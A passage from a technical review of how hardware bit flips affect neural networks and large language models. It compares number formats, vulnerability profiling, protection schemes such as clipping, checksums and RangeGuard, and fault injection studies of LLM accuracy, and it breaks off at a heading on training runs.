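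Without faults, E4M11 was on average only 0.23% less accurate than FP32. INT16 has no exponent to corrupt but represented values less precisely than E4M11, and INT8 lost more accuracy on the harder tasks. Haripriya and Tudu describe the choice of format as a way to gain reliability without added overhead, which is true only if the hardware already supports E4M11, a custom format.

### Which faults redundancy absorbs

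Large networks often have more parameters than they need and represent the same feature in several places. This redundancy helps when a fault removes or slightly changes one contribution. In Azziz and colleagues' FP32 network, flipping bit 29 made a weight almost zero, yet accuracy barely changed. Pruning, which removes the least useful parameters, reduces this protection. When Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues pruned 99% of the rectifier network's parameters, the average share of labels changed by a flip rose by almost half. As they point out in their earlier study of activation functions, the pruned network also has far fewer parameters for faults to hit, so it may still have fewer harmful errors over time.

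Redundancy does not protect a network when a bit flip makes a weight enormous. If one term in a sum is 10^37, the other 999 terms, each about 0.5, have no influence on the result. Hong and colleagues tested this by doubling the width of every layer in a digit classifier. The share of vulnerable parameters stayed at about 50%, while their number rose from 10,972 to 42,812.

A NaN can corrupt the output even when it arises in a part of the network that is almost unused. The deepest layers of the unpruned road-scene network contributed almost nothing to its output, and ordinary large errors there faded before reaching it. But some of these layers' batch normalisation scale factors were close to 1, and a flip that turned one into NaN could still corrupt the pixel labels.

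Tolerance of many random errors is weak evidence that a network tolerates bit flips. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a classifier lost no more than 5% accuracy when random errors corrupted 2,600 of its 2.5 million parameters. If those errors had been random bit flips in FP32 weights, about 80 would have hit a top exponent bit. Hong and colleagues' results suggest that dozens of those 80 flips would each have been enough to cause a larger loss.

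A network's depth does not reliably predict its failure rate. With FP32, bit flips in latches changed the top answer in 1.62% of runs of NiN, which has 12 layers, and in 0.38% of runs of AlexNet, which has eight. Li and colleagues attribute such differences partly to AlexNet's normalisation steps, which NiN lacks. With FP16, the rates were nearly equal, at 0.28% for NiN and 0.32% for AlexNet.

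## Finding and protecting the most vulnerable layers

Reagen and colleagues found that some layers tolerate thousands of times more bit errors than others in the same network. Protecting every layer equally therefore uses time and chip area on layers that benefit little. Designers can instead estimate how much each part of a network contributes to its failures, called a *vulnerability profile*, and protect the parts that contribute most.

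### How to make a profile

The experimenter picks one part of the network, such as a layer, a channel or a type of operation, injects faults only there and counts how many are critical. Repeating this for every part shows where a single fault does the most harm. It does not yet show where most failures come from, because some parts receive far more faults than others. Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues (2020), in *HarDNN*, therefore multiply two probabilities for each part:

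vulnerability = chance that a fault lands there × chance that a fault there changes the answer

The numbers below are invented to show the effect of this multiplication in a network with three layers.

| Layer | Chance that a fault there is critical | Share of faults that land there | Product | Share of all critical faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6% | 1% | 0.06% | 7% |
| Middle | 0.5% | 80% | 0.40% | 48% |
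| Last | 2% | 19% | 0.38% | 45% |

A fault in the first layer is 12 times as likely to be critical as one in the middle layer, but the middle layer causes almost seven times as many failures in total.

The layer that causes the most failures is not always the best one to protect first. If the overhead of protection is proportional to a layer's size, protecting the first layer takes 1% of the overhead of full protection and prevents 7% of the critical faults, while protecting the middle layer takes 80% and prevents 48%. A designer who can accept only a small overhead should start with the first layer.

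The chance that a fault lands in a given part of the network depends on the kind of fault. HarDNN assumes that ECC protects the memory, so it estimates this chance from each part's share of multiplications. For memory faults, the share of stored bits is a better measure. A convolution reuses each weight many times, so it ranks higher for computation faults than for memory faults. If a campaign applies the same bit error rate to every layer, larger layers already receive more flips, and multiplying by size would count size twice.

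HarDNN profiles *feature maps*, the grids of activations that each filter in a convolution produces. Single activations are too fine a unit because moving an object within the picture changes which ones matter. On average, 30% of the feature maps accounted for 76% of the wrong answers.

### Cheaper rankings from gradients and curvature

Injecting faults into every feature map of a network is slow. ResNet50, an image classifier, has 26,560 feature maps, and about 2,000 injections into each took 35.5 hours on one GPU. In HarDNN, Mahmoud and colleagues reduced the number of injections by measuring how much each fault changed the loss, instead of only whether it changed the label. Most faults don't change the label but still shift the loss slightly, so every run adds information. With this measure, 256 injections per feature map gave almost the same vulnerability profile for ResNet50 as 2,048.

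The team also tried six rankings that need no fault injection. One, based on average gradient size, took 2.5 hours on ResNet50 and about five minutes on GoogleNet, where injection took 8.2 hours. But the six varied widely in how well they matched a reference profile from injections on separate images, and none matched it as well as the injection-based rankings.

*FKeras* (Weng, Meza and colleagues, 2024) compared such rankings with the results of flipping every weight bit in turn. It tested three small networks designed to compress sensor data at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where radiation is about 1,000 times as strong as in space, and one small image classifier. All four store weights as low-precision integers or fixed-point numbers. A bit counted as sensitive if flipping it raised a compression network's error above its normal average or changed any of the classifier's correct answers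 on 8,313 test images.

Their ranking uses the *Hessian*, the table of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights. The full table has n² entries for n weights, so FKeras calculates only its k largest eigenvalues λᵢ and their directions vᵢ. With θ as the list of all weights, the scores are

score = Σ λᵢ (vᵢ · θ) vᵢ

This gives each weight a score. FKeras ranks the top bits of all weights by this score, then all the second bits, and so on. The table shows the rank correlation with exhaustive injection, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance.

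| Network | Sensitive bits | All bits: bit order alone | All bits: curvature | Top bits: gradient | Top bits: curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small sensor network | 100% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Medium sensor network | 63.5% | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Large sensor network | 6.5% | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Image classifier | 82.7% | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

Across all bits, curvature is barely better than the simple rule of taking the top bits first. It helps more when choosing among weights at a fixed bit position. That advantage is uncertain for the medium network, because the value for the top bits is 0.508 in the paper's text but 0.75 in its chart.

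These rankings help experimenters decide where to inject faults first, but they can't replace injection. An experimenter following the curvature ranking would have to test about 18% of the medium network's bits to find all of the most sensitive 1%. Statistical sampling did worse. One version of Ruospo and colleagues' 2023 method missed 76% of the sensitive bits in the image classifier, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because the method estimates failure rates and does not try to list every sensitive bit.

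### Duplicating the worst parts

A designer can use a profile to identify the most vulnerable calculations, run them twice and compare the results. HarDNN selects feature maps by their total contribution to failures and duplicates the filters that produce them. A mismatch reveals an error, which the system must then handle, for example by repeating the calculation. In SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, covering 90% of the errors required less than 30% more multiplications. Selecting feature maps by their contribution per multiplication might reduce the extra computation further, as in the invented example.

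Duplication works well for transient faults, which are unlikely to hit both copies. But if a permanently defective circuit computes both, it can produce the same wrong value twice, and comparing the results won't reveal the error.

The collider networks need correction as well as detection because their chips reload the weights only every four hours, and radiation flips about 960 weight bits in that time. The chips' designers store every weight bit three times and take a majority vote, which adds 200% to the weight storage. Weng and colleagues simulated protecting only the 63.5% of bits that had proved sensitive in single-flip tests. This prevented every error in the medium network, even though about 350 flips per trial still landed in unprotected bits. The added weight storage would fall from 200% to 127%.

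### Clipping activations

Clipping limits the size of an error without repeating any calculation. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) describes Ranger, a tool that runs a network on training data, records the largest value each activation function produces, and then caps the function's output at that value. If the normal maximum is 10 and a flip produces 10^30, the next layer receives 10. Errors can also grow between one activation function and the next, so Ranger caps the outputs of some operations in between.

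One study injected single bit flips into arithmetic results, assuming that ECC protected the memory. Clipping reduced the rate of silent corruptions from 14.92% to 0.44% in image classifiers and from 23.76% to 2.49% in networks that steer a car. In one steering example, a fault changed the angle from 156.58° to −46.47°, but with clipping the network gave 156.91° despite the fault. Clipping added an average overhead of 0.53%.

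Clipping values at a limit learned from training data could cut off legitimate values, but this was rare. In VGG16, values exceeded the limit in only 5 of 50,000 fault-free cases, and accuracy did not fall in any network. Clipping can't correct a wrong value that stays inside the normal range, and a simple test for values above the limit misses NaNs. Clipping also adds little protection to networks that use 8-bit integers, because that format already limits every stored value.

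### Protecting sensitive bits and their ranges

Flips in the top exponent bit cause most of the damage in floating-point weights, so that bit is an obvious candidate for extra copies. Ahmadilivani, Roots and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of ECCs in Vision Transformers*, overwrite the two lowest mantissa bits of each weight with copies of the top exponent bit. Before the network runs, a program takes a majority vote among the three bits. The method uses no extra memory and had no measurable effect on accuracy, though the vote takes a little time.

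They compared this three-copy method with standard ECC on two small *vision transformers*, image networks with the same basic design as language models. Without protection, accuracy fell sharply at a bit error rate of 10^−8, or about two flips in the FP32 models. ECC kept accuracy high up to 10^−5 and used 12.5% more memory with 64-bit blocks or 7% more with 128-bit blocks. The three-copy method kept the networks working at 3 × 10^−5, and combining it with ECC kept them working at 10^−4.

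The copies can outperform ECC because they fail only if two of three particular bits flip, whereas ECC can't correct a block if any two of its bits flip. At a bit flip rate of 3 × 10^−5, a rough calculation gives an average of 0.36 wrong top exponent bits in the FP32 model with ECC on 64-bit blocks, and 0.015 with the copies. But ECC also detects blocks with two flips, so a real system could stop instead of using them, while a wrong vote among the copies goes undetected.

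RangeGuard, a design by Ko and colleagues, protects the approximate size of each number. It divides all possible values into a few ranges, for example below 2, from 2 to 4, from 4 to 8, and above 8. When the memory controller writes a block, it calculates check data from the ranges of the values and stores it in the space GPUs already reserve for ECC. When it reads the block, it recalculates the ranges and uses the check data to find any that have changed. If a flip has turned 0.3 into 10^38, the controller restores the range "below 2" and supplies a typical value from it, such as 0.5. If a mantissa flip has turned 0.3 into 0.35, the value is still in the same range, so the controller does not correct it.

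This approach can handle multi-bit failures that ordinary ECC cannot. One version of RangeGuard limits the error after any fault within an aligned group of 32 bits, and another can handle faults in two such groups in a 256-bit block. In tests with a mix of single-bit and multi-bit faults, the language model Llama-3.1-8B kept almost all its accuracy up to a bit error rate of 10^−7. Without protection, its accuracy dropped sharply at around 10^−10.

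RangeGuard adds one clock cycle to each memory read, which slowed a simulated GPU by 0.008% on average. But it requires a new memory controller, so owners of existing GPUs can't install it. Approximate repair is also unsuitable for data such as program code, so the controller would still use ordinary ECC for that data.

Some existing AI accelerators have a small region of memory that is free from bit flips. *SAVE* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) places the most vulnerable data and calculations there, while a CPU checks for errors in parallel. In tests, models for vision, robotics and decision-making kept their accuracy under about 4,000 bit flips and ran less than 9% slower. A larger model's vulnerable data might not fit in the reliable region.

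### Checksums on chosen multiplications

A checksum can detect an error in a matrix multiplication without repeating all of it. In the earlier example, the first row of A is (1, 2) and W has the rows (0.5, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.4). The first row of the correct product C is (0.7, 1.0), whose entries add up to 1.7. The chip can also get this total by adding up each row of W, which gives 0.7 and 0.5, and then computing 1 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.7.

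Suppose a fault changes the 1.0 in C to 5.0. The row now adds up to 5.7 instead of 1.7, a difference of 4. To locate the error, the chip compares a second pair of totals in which the first column counts once and the second column twice. These totals are 10.7 and 2.7, which differ by 8. Dividing 8 by 4 gives 2, so the error is in the second column, and subtracting 4 restores the correct value. The method assumes at most one error per row.

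Checksums can miss memory faults. If a weight is already wrong when the chip adds up the rows of W, both totals contain the same error and match. To catch the error, the program has to calculate and store the row sums while the weights are still correct.

Rounding also makes the two totals differ slightly, so the program needs a threshold high enough to avoid false alarms but low enough to catch real errors. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) calculates a threshold for each row from the averages and spread of the numbers. For BF16, the thresholds were 48 to 158 times the actual rounding error, and the check caught every flip in the top five exponent bits without raising false alarms. The average slowdown on Huawei's Ascend processors was 11.98%. Checking the result before the chip rounds it to 16 bits makes the check about 1,000 times more sensitive, but requires changes to the multiplication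 code.

Huang and colleagues used a profile to reduce this overhead in language models. They applied checksums only to multiplications that keep or reduce the number of values per token, because errors there had done more harm than errors in multiplications that increase it. Across three models and four sets of tasks, this recovered 80% to 90% of the accuracy lost to faults. The protected multiplications made up about 31% of the total multiplication work.

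The team estimated the 31% by dividing the number of arithmetic operations in the protected multiplications by the number in all multiplications. They did not measure the slowdown. The estimate leaves out the time needed to move data, although the team notes that memory access already limits the speed of language models and that checksums require more of it. If full protection slowed a model by 12%, as on the Ascend processors, protecting 31% of the work might slow it by about 4%, but only if time were proportional to operations.

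The checksum's overhead also depends on the number of tokens. The checksum that Huang and colleagues describe adds up the activations of all tokens and multiplies the result by the weights, which takes as much arithmetic as processing one more token. This is negligible for a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but it doubles the arithmetic for a single generated token.

The recovery figures also need careful reading. The highest, 90.31%, was for Microsoft's Phi model on school mathematics problems. In the team's main experiments, computation faults reduced Phi's accuracy on these problems by only about 0.1 percentage points, so the figure may describe recovery of a very small loss.

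They also tried generating the first token of each answer twice and comparing the two. This check detected 82.2% of the faults that reduced accuracy, and it increased the measured time to the first token by 3.37%. The check works only with greedy decoding.

In another experiment, converting Phi's most fragile multiplications to INT8 raised its accuracy under faults on a set of science questions from 81.76% to 83.01%, but lowered its fault-free accuracy from 85.20% to 84.39%. The change would therefore improve overall accuracy only if faults affected more than about 39% of answers, far more than in any working system.

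### Whether a profile applies elsewhere

HarDNN provides some evidence against the common objection that a profile is valid only for the faults, number format and inputs used to make it. Its three fault models replaced an activation with a random floating-point value, replaced it with a random INT8 value, or flipped one bit of an INT8 value. The total number of failures differed across the three, but each feature map's share of them stayed nearly the same.

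However, all three fault models kept the corrupted value within or close to the network's normal range. None produced the enormous values that follow a flip in the top exponent bit, so the agreement may not extend to ordinary floating-point faults. *RAPID-DNN* (2026) is more cautious and profiles each network separately for each of seven kinds of fault, including sign flips, bursts and flips in low-order bits.

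The number format also limits which methods transfer between networks. Gradients and curvature are better suited to the collider's 6-bit weights, where a flip changes a weight by at most 2, than to FP32 weights. Copying the top exponent bit is impossible in an integer format, which has no exponent bits.

HarDNN's predicted coverage closely matched the coverage on images not used in the ranking. Those images came from the same data set, though, so the test does not show whether a profile made from clear photographs would apply to images taken in fog. Designers can check this by repeating a small part of the campaign on the new inputs.

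Layer-by-layer vulnerability profiles are least useful for permanent defects. A chip uses the same multipliers for many layers, so one broken multiplier can corrupt all those layers, and protecting a few leaves the rest exposed. Researchers can predict which values a defect would corrupt only if they know how the chip assigns calculations to its circuits.

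## Experiments on large language models answering prompts

A language model generates its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so a fault that changes one word can alter everything after it. Damage is also harder to measure than in an image classifier because many different wordings may be correct. Estimates of the damage matter to designers because protection adds overhead. According to *ReaLM* (2025), accelerators for language models often keep a large voltage margin or use checksums to avoid errors.

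### An early estimate of one flip in a hundred

In *Resilience Assessment of Large Language Models under Transient Hardware Faults*, Agarwal, Chan and Pattabiraman (2023) flipped single bits in five models, including GPT-2 and the translation model T5. They used the compiler-level tool LLTFI to inject more than 210,000 faults into a CPU's floating-point instructions. According to an online summary of the paper, between 0.2% and 1.9% of the flips changed the output, averaging 0.9%. A page from the same laboratory at the University of British Columbia, *Resilience Assessment of ML Models under Hardware Faults*, describes the models as "quite resilient".

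The estimate leaves out memory faults, which the team assumed ECC would correct, and faults in a program's control flow, which usually crash it. Sun and colleagues point out that the models had only 39 to 223 million weights and were tested on just ten inputs per data set.

Some of the changed outputs were harmless. When T5 translated a sentence about the House observing a minute's silence, one corrupted run produced "Le Parlement" instead of "L'Assemblée", which keeps the meaning. Another run changed the meaning, producing a sentence about someone called Zaharie having had the chance to speak.

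The level at which faults are injected also affects such estimates. In six machine-learning programs, the UBC team found that TensorFI, which corrupts the results of whole operations, underestimated reliability 3.5-fold on average compared with LLTFI. Agarwal (2023) explains in *Resilience assessment of machine learning applications under hardware faults* that TensorFI assumes every fault reaches an operation's output, whereas many flips in single instructions disappear before then. Other tools that alter finished activations make the same assumption, so they may also overstate the damage from computation faults.

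### Three larger studies

Sun and colleagues tested models, most with 7 or 8 billion weights, on nine data sets covering multiple-choice questions, school mathematics, translation, summarisation and reading comprehension. ECC would correct a single flip in memory, so they simulated a memory fault by flipping two random bits of one weight, which then stayed wrong for the whole answer. The experiments took about 4,800 GPU hours.

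Huang and colleagues flipped one bit per run and controlled when the fault occurred. They used 13 tasks, including code generation, and made ten injections per question in each setting. Chai and colleagues injected faults into GPU instructions, so their flips could also corrupt memory addresses and crash the program.

| Study | Model size (weights) | Fault | What counts as damage | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
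| Agarwal and colleagues | 39–223 million | One bit in a CPU instruction | Any changed output | Over 210,000 injections |
| Sun and colleagues | 1.5–32 billion | Two bits of a weight, or one or two bits of an activation | Lost accuracy or text quality | Over 13 million injections |
| Huang and colleagues | 3.8–42 billion | Usually one bit of a weight or activation | Lost accuracy | About 3,000 GPU hours |
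| Chai and colleagues | 124 million–3.2 billion | One to eight bits in GPU registers | Any changed token, or a crash | 4,000 runs per model for the overall failure rates |

### How much accuracy the models lose

In Sun and colleagues' experiments, faults lowered scores by an average of 2.28% relative to the fault-free score. The largest loss was 13.09%, for Qwen2.5-7B under memory faults on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

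That loss probably came from the roughly one fault in eight that destroyed the answer, while most of the others had little effect. When two of a weight's 16 bits flip at random, the top exponent bit is one of them 12.5% of the time. On the same problems, memory faults made 13.28% of outputs repetitive or meaningless, and none of these outputs came from faults that flipped only mantissa bits.

Huang and colleagues tested each bit position separately by injecting computation faults while the model processed the prompt. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Microsoft's Phi model scored 84.00% without faults, 62.79% after flips in the top exponent bit, and between 80.46% and 92.89% after flips elsewhere. Random faults are unlikely to improve a model by almost nine points, so the higher scores probably result from either a small sample or a different subset of questions.

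Despite this noise, the drop at the top exponent bit agrees with the team's main results. A loss of 21.2 points at one of 16 bit positions averages to 1.33 points across all positions, close to the 1.29 points Phi lost in the main experiment, where the flips hit random positions.

Double flips fit the same explanation, since two flips are twice as likely as one to include the top exponent bit. Averaged over all 13 tasks, Phi scored 65.5% without faults, 63.97% with one flipped bit in a weight and 61.92% with two. The total loss more than doubled, from 1.6 to 3.6 points, though Huang and colleagues call the second drop slight.

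Sun and colleagues' results matched Huang and colleagues' ranking of number formats, in which BF16 was the least resilient. Sun and colleagues also compressed Qwen2.5-7B to 8 and then to 4 bits per weight, and both versions kept nearly all their accuracy under two-bit memory faults.

In *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2025) present FlipGuard, a defence that protects exponent bits and fine-tunes the model to correct itself. Together, these measures improved GPT-2's perplexity under faults by 36.35 points compared with an unprotected model. The team focuses mainly on cheap or outdated hardware, which often lacks ECC.

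### Garbled and subtly wrong answers

Sun and colleagues divided the wrong answers into garbled text, such as endless repetition, and fluent text with wrong information. In one math solution, a fault changed a plus sign to a minus sign in the second step, and the model carried the mistake through to a wrong final answer. A simple filter could catch much of the garbled text, but the altered solution reads like normal output.

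Computation faults garbled 0.89% to 1.21% of outputs on the mathematics problems, far fewer than memory faults did. In most of the team's tests, subtle errors outnumbered garbled outputs. But the team checked answers against the correct ones, not against the model's answers in the fault-free run, so some of the subtle errors may be mistakes the model makes even without faults.

Multiple-choice scores fell by 1.65% on average, compared with 3.2% for generated text and 3.85% for the mathematics problems. The multiple-choice tests work like classification, so a small shift in the scores the model gives the options often leaves its choice unchanged. Generating an answer involves many more steps at which the model can produce a wrong token.

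Code generation, which Sun and colleagues did not test, lost more accuracy than any other task in Huang and colleagues' experiments, including mathematics. Accuracy on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, fell by up to 5.0 percentage points averaged over three models, or 12% of the fault-free score. The largest average drop on their mathematics problems was 2.2 points.

Tasks that a model does badly can look misleadingly robust. In a multilingual reasoning test that included Estonian and Haitian Creole, the models scored close to chance even without faults, so faults could not lower their accuracy much.

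Writing out the reasoning before the answer, known as *chain of thought*, seemed to make models more resilient to faults. Sun and colleagues found that computation faults during the reasoning barely changed the final answer, because the model sometimes recovered from a wrong token. However, these faults never hit the tokens of the final answer, which were the only tokens they could hit in the comparison runs without reasoning. Memory faults lasted through both stages and still reduced accuracy by about a tenth when the model used reasoning.

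The way a model searches for its answer also affects its resilience. *Beam search* keeps several candidate texts and chooses the one with the highest overall probability, so it can drop a candidate that contains an unlikely corrupted token. It made models fine-tuned for translation and summarisation more resilient to computation faults, but keeping more than two candidates brought no clear further benefit. Longer prompts can also help. When Huang and colleagues increased the number of worked examples in the prompt from none to ten, Phi's accuracy under faults on ARC, a set of school science questions, rose from 78.46% to 81.76%.

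### When the fault occurs

The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over Huang and colleagues' three main models, for faults at each of the three stages their tool can target. "Comp." means computation faults and "mem." means memory faults.

| Task | No fault | Prompt, comp. | Prompt, mem. | First token, comp. | First token, mem. | Later token, comp. | Later token, mem. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
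| ARC (multiple choice) | 76.31 | 75.73 | 74.93 | 73.41 | 75.82 | 76.22 | 76.31 |
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 83.71 | 82.81 | 82.05 | 79.47 | 83.12 | 83.71 | 83.71 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 61.22 | 60.39 | 59.29 | 59.97 | 59.02 | 60.47 | 60.23 |
| HumanEval (code) | 42.43 | 40.18 | 38.23 | 38.48 | 37.43 | 41.99 | 41.85 |

In the first two tasks, the first token decides the answer, so faults in later tokens have almost no effect.

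These results help explain an apparent disagreement over whether memory faults or computation faults are worse. Sun and colleagues found memory faults consistently more harmful. In Huang and colleagues' first-token tests, computation faults did more damage on all nine tasks with fixed answer options, while memory faults did more damage on all four tasks with generated answers.

Much of the difference comes from when the weight is corrupted. Sun and colleagues corrupted a weight before the model read the prompt, so the error affected every prompt token. If a weight is corrupted just before the first output token, the stored attention keys and values of the earlier tokens remain intact. The error can then affect only one token if the answer is one token long, but in a longer answer it affects every later token as well. A computation fault, by contrast, affects a single pass through the model.

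The number format may also contribute. In FP16, flipping the top exponent bit turns a weight of 0.02 into about 1,300, which the model then multiplies by an activation that is often small. The same flip turns an activation of 0.5 directly into 32,768. In BF16, the format of Sun and colleagues' uncompressed Qwen model, both errors are so large that this difference hardly matters.

Some positions in a long answer are more sensitive to faults than others. Huang and colleagues took one mathematics problem and injected 100 faults at every fourth token from the 4th to the 64th. Accuracy stayed at about 100% for most positions but fell by up to 10% for two. The team suspects that numbers used in the calculation are more sensitive than words such as "the".

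### Weak points inside the model

A language model consists of a stack of *blocks*, each with an attention step followed by a small network that expands and then shrinks the row of numbers for each token. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, computation faults in the last few blocks did only modestly more harm than those in earlier blocks. On ARC, Phi scored between 81.26% and 82.21% with faults in any of its first 29 blocks and between 80.16% and 80.39% with faults in the last three. Its fault-free score was 85.20%, so even faults in early blocks lowered the score by about three points or more, although later blocks could have corrected them.

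Other studies found different patterns across layers. Agarwal and colleagues reported similar sensitivity in all layers, while Chai and colleagues found that the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B was by far the most fragile, with an error rate close to 30%. This may be partly because they counted any changed token as a corruption, even though an error in the first layer can change the wording without making the answer wrong.

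Within the last block, faults did the most damage in the multiplication that shrinks each token's row, lowering BoolQ scores by 7 to 10 points depending on the model. The multiplication that expands the row was the most robust. Huang and colleagues explain that expanding spreads an error over more numbers, while shrinking concentrates it. But the shrinking step is also the last multiplication in the block, so fewer operations remain to absorb the error, and their test does not separate the two explanations.

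The attention cache was less sensitive than the weights. Flipping bits in the stored keys and values reduced ARC accuracy by 0.23 to 0.78 points, though the cache takes up more memory in longer conversations, which exposes more bits to faults. Phi scored 82.50% with faults in layer 8's cache and 73.33% with faults in layer 9's, which the team takes as a sign that some layers matter much more for context. Both scores are whole multiples of 1/120, so they may come from only 120 runs each, in which case the nine-point gap could be due to chance.

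Both layer-level studies injected faults only inside the blocks, so they did not test the output layer, which turns the final activations into a score for every possible token. The output layer was the most fragile component in all six models that Chai and colleagues tested. In Qwen3-0.6B, more than 18% of the errors that appeared in the output layer changed the text, compared with roughly 3% to 6% for attention and the small networks in the blocks, and generally under 2% for normalisation. The output layer is also large relative to the rest of a small model. In Qwen3-0.6B, it multiplies by a table of 151,936 × 1,024 numbers, equivalent to about a quarter of the model's weights.

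### Crashes that layer-level tools cannot produce

Flipping one random bit in a GPU register caused a crash or a changed output in 21.7% of Chai and colleagues' runs, averaged over the six models, and nearly all of these failures were crashes. A separate experiment with 3,000 runs per model produced 200 silent corruptions. If that is the total for all six models, the rate is about 1.1%, close to the 0.9% that Agarwal and colleagues found by injecting faults into CPU instructions. The per-bit results support this reading, since most bit positions had silent corruption rates around or below 1%.

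Most of the crashes involved illegal memory accesses, which layer-level tools cannot cause. The accuracy losses that Sun, Huang and their colleagues report therefore come almost entirely from runs that finish. If register faults are common on real GPUs, users could see many more interrupted answers than wrong ones.

Crashes also depend less than silent corruptions on which bit flips. Silent corruptions were concentrated in bit 30, the top exponent bit of an FP32 number, where the rate reached 24.2% in the Llama models. Flips in the lower bits crashed about 17% of runs, and flips in the middle bits about 22%. The lowest bit was an exception, with a crash rate of 26.4%. A likely reason is that GPU addresses usually have to be multiples of the data size, and flipping the lowest bit breaks that rule.

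With eight flips in the same run, the failure rate rose to 85.6%. Eight independent faults, each with a 21.7% chance of causing a failure, would give 85.9%. The flips therefore seem to act almost independently, and studying one fault at a time loses little as long as the faults are unrelated, unlike those from a defective circuit that repeats the same error.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A *mixture-of-experts* model replaces the small network in each block with several alternatives, called *experts*, and a *router* sends each token to a few of them. A fault in an expert doesn't affect the output if the router never sends a token to that expert.

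Studies disagree on whether mixture-of-experts models are more reliable overall than ordinary ones. Huang and colleagues compared Phi with a mixture-of-experts model from the same series. Memory faults during prompt processing lowered ARC accuracy by 1.38 points in the ordinary model and by 0.66 points in the mixture-of-experts model. On BoolQ, the losses were 2.33 and 1.50 points. Sun and colleagues found that their mixture-of-experts version of Llama did slightly worse than an ordinary Llama model on multiple-choice questions, but better at translation and reading comprehension.

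The two teams describe different routing patterns. In Sun and colleagues' model, the router chose two of eight experts for each token, so about a quarter of the prompt's tokens used any given expert. Attention then spread the error to the other tokens and changed which experts were chosen in later blocks. Huang and colleagues report that only 20% to 30% of experts were active at all on their questions, which would leave most faulty experts unused. Differences in training may also have affected Sun and colleagues' comparison, because an independent developer made their mixture model and Meta made the ordinary Llama model.

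A model with a lower loss per fault can still have a higher total loss if it has more weights. The Phi mixture has 41.9 billion weights and the ordinary model 3.8 billion, so at the same bit error rate the mixture would have about 11 times as many memory faults. Even with half the loss per fault on ARC, its expected total loss would be about five times as large.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a fault in the router can send tokens to different experts without damaging any expert. Sun and colleagues injected two-bit memory faults into the routers during translation, and the routers selected different experts in 78.6% of the runs. At least one token of the translation changed in 47.4% of those runs, or 37% of all runs. Average translation quality fell by only about 2%, so many of the changes were probably minor. Huang and colleagues note that the router holds less than 0.1% of the weights,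 so a random fault rarely hits it.

### Model size

The studies also disagree about whether larger models are more fragile.

| Study | Comparison | Larger models were |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Filling in missing words | More often corrupted |
| Sun and colleagues | Five sizes of Qwen2.5, multiple-choice questions | About equally resilient |
| Chai and colleagues | Crashes and corruptions combined, two sizes in each of three families | Less fragile |
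| Chai and colleagues | Errors that reached a component's output | Less fragile for GPT-2 and Qwen3, 15% more fragile for Llama 3.2 |

Chai and colleagues' combined rate consists mostly of crashes, which depend on how the GPU code handles addresses and registers, so the rate can fall as models get larger even if the larger networks tolerate errors no better. In their results for single components, which exclude faults that disappear early, larger models no longer had a consistent advantage.

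Sun and colleagues found no clear trend in vulnerability with model size, but earlier in the same paper they warn that larger models become increasingly vulnerable to memory faults. The two statements are compatible if the warning refers to failures per model and the experiment to failures per fault. A model with 32 billion weights has about 21 times as many bits to corrupt as one with 1.5 billion, so it would fail more often even if each fault were equally harmful.

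### Changes in language, format and safety behaviour

Accuracy scores can miss other changes in what a model writes. Huang and colleagues noticed that faults sometimes made a DeepSeek model switch from English to Chinese, the other main language in its training data, but they do not say how often. Agarwal and colleagues also saw T5 mix languages in its translations.

Damaged models may also stop following the required answer format before they stop producing correct answers. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged eight models by adding noise, setting weights to zero, or removing neurons and layers. On a task that required the model to write its answer twice, 83% of the errors at intermediate damage were outputs that broke the required template, and 79% of those outputs still contained the correct answer. An automatic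 scorer that requires the template would mark all of those outputs wrong.

Wang and Bagci tested noise rather than bit flips. Noise spreads small errors across many weights, whereas the most harmful bit flips create one enormous number, so the order of failure could differ. They also found that damaged models drifted towards familiar answers. The switch to Chinese could be a similar effect, but a few cases are not enough to tell.

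The benchmarks in the four fault injection studies measure ability, not whether a damaged model still refuses harmful requests. The closest is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods. Sun and colleagues found that the TruthfulQA score changed by only 0.04% on average, and that computation faults raised it. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, computation faults at the first token lowered the score by 2.4 points. Attackers who choose which bits to flip can make a model produce harmful content, according to *LM-Fix* (2025). To find out whether random flips also weaken refusals, researchers would have to repeat the fault injection experiments with harmful prompts and compare the refusal rate with that of fault-free runs.

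## Experiments on training runs

A computation fault during inference can spoil an answer but leaves the model intact. During training, a fault that lasts one clock cycle can change weights that the program keeps using for weeks, because training writes its results back into the model. A wrong number can also stay in the *optimiser*, which turns gradients into weight changes, because most optimisers keep running averages of past gradients. In *data-parallel* training, many GPUs each hold a copy of the model and compute gradients on their own share of the data. The GPUs then average their gradients, so one GPU's error reaches every copy.

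### From a wrong activation to a wrong gradient

Suppose a layer multiplies an activation x = 0.5 by a weight w = 0.2. In the backward pass, the program receives a number δ = 0.1, which describes how the loss responds to the layer's output, and uses it twice:

gradient of the weight = x × δ = 0.05

gradient passed back to the previous layer = w × δ = 0.02

Suppose x is an FP16 number and a flip in its top exponent bit turns it into 32,768 during the forward pass. The layer's output rises from 0.1 to about 6,554, and a later normalisation step may remove most of this increase. But the program has stored the corrupted x for the backward pass, so if δ is still 0.1, the weight's gradient is about 3,277. Averaging over 16 GPUs reduces this to about 205, which is still 4,000 times the normal value.

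A bit flip in δ, the gradient backpropagated to a layer, corrupts both the layer's weight gradient and the gradient passed to the layer before it, so the error spreads to every earlier layer. A flip in a weight gradient that has already been computed affects only that weight.

### One huge gradient in Adam

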